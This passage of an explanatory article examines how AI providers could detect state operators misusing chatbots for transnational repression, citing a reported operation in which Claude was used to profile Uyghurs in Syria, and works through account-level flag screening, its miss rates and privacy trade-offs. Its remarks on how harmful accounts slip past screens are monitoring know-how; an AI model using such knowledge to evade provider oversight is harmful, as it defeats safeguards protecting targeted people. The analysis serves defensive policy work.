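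In one operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the operator gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had it organise them into structured data. The operator also used Claude to profile people who were short of money or separated from their families, find particular Uyghur businesses, and write messages in Syrian Arabic to recruit informants. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

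Claude declined several requests in this operation, including some for covert interrogation. But translating a message or finding a shop is harmless in almost any other setting. A marketing firm might also monitor social media and sort people by location, but it would have much less reason to record who has relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. S2T's platform, described earlier, also combined location with political leaning, and screening for that combination might have caught it sooner than screening for the word "dissident".

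A similar approach is to count flags across each account. Suppose the 10 million requests in the illustration come from 500,000 accounts, with 20 requests each, and the 100 harmful ones come from five accounts. The provider reviews an account only after the screen has flagged at least three of its requests. If the wrong flags fall at random, fewer than one innocent account on average will reach three flags, while all five harmful accounts almost certainly will.

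But wrong flags don't fall at random. A reporter who covers Xinjiang, a lawyer for refugees and a scholar of policing will set off the screen again and again. If there are 200 such accounts, the result looks quite different:

| What staff review | Number flagged | Correctly flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | About 10,090 | 90 | 0.9 per cent |
| Accounts with three or more flags, if mistakes are random | 5 or 6 | 5 | About 90 per cent |
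| Accounts with three or more flags, with 200 that often write about repression | About 206 | 5 | About 2 per cent |

Most flags are still wrong in the last case, but reviewing 206 accounts is manageable, and investigators can learn more from 20 requests than from one. For example, a reporter's account will probably contain drafts of articles. An account that serves a police force may contain daily reports in an official template, as in Anthropic's stability-maintenance case.

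The calculation also assumes that the screen catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, which is far too high when most of the work is programming. If it caught only 10 per cent, an account with 20 harmful requests would have about a 32 per cent chance of reaching three flags, and most of the five harmful accounts would probably escape review. Judging code better and looking at more of an account's activity therefore depend on each other.

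A provider can't see the whole project if the work is spread over several companies, but sharing information helps. Anthropic found a network of fake political commentary in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed banned users returning to its service. There was no sign of the Kenyan government in that case, but the same kind of tip could expose a surveillance project. Sharing can't help when an operator does all the work with a model on its own computers.

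### What this costs in privacy

A provider has to keep an account's requests for some time and link them together to discover that the account has been locating people and looking for their weaknesses. It has to do this for every account, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are dangerous. Most of the stored requests will be innocent, and some will be intimate, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

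The records could also become a tool for repression. A provider that reads people's messages, infers a political purpose and lists their accounts is doing something uncomfortably close to what it wants to prevent. In the last row of the table, nearly everyone on the list writes about repression, and some may be its victims. A government could use the list to find them. The provider should therefore ask who could legally demand the data, a question that Singapore's ministers overlooked.

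The provider can reduce the danger by keeping less data about requests. For instance, software could record only that an account has asked for help with finding people's locations, and delete the request itself after a few days. Investigators would see the full text of later requests only if the account went on to combine several such tasks. The provider could also log every time an employee viewed an account's records. Keeping less data would leave investigators with less material for telling a reporter from a police officer, and users with less evidence for appealing a ban.

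*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the summary by Pundyk and her co-authors, explains that courts and investigators have already dealt with cases in which digital repression across borders led to physical harm. The researchers therefore ask AI providers to preserve detailed records of such incidents, including evidence of who was responsible. They acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and is still contested.

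The two aims conflict less if the provider keeps records past the usual deletion date only in confirmed cases. In the illustration, it could preserve the records of five accounts under strict access rules and delete the rest on schedule. It would have to decide quickly, because the deletion date may pass before a dissident learns of an operation and finds a lawyer.

The researchers also want companies to warn the people an operation has targeted. Google and Apple already notify users when they detect attacks by state-backed hackers. An AI company has a harder task, because the targets usually aren't its customers. It may know a petitioner's name from a surveillance report but have no safe way to reach her, since a message to her phone could alert the police watching it. Pundyk and her co-authors suggest notifying whole communities instead, in languages and formats they can understand. A warning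 to Uyghur organisations, for example, could describe how the recruiters in Syria approached people without naming anyone they had profiled.

Such a warning can also frighten people, which is part of what the repressive government wanted. The warning is more useful if it explains what to watch for and how sure the company is about who was responsible. As of 8 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no public response to these proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

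Anthropic already shares information about some operations with other companies and with authorities where it considers this appropriate. Providers need to be especially careful about which authorities they tell about repression. A provider that discovers a stolen bank password can usually tell the police in the victim's country. But in Mali, the intelligence service was the customer for the surveillance platform, so a report to the national authorities could have given them the evidence against themselves and the names of anyone who had helped expose them.
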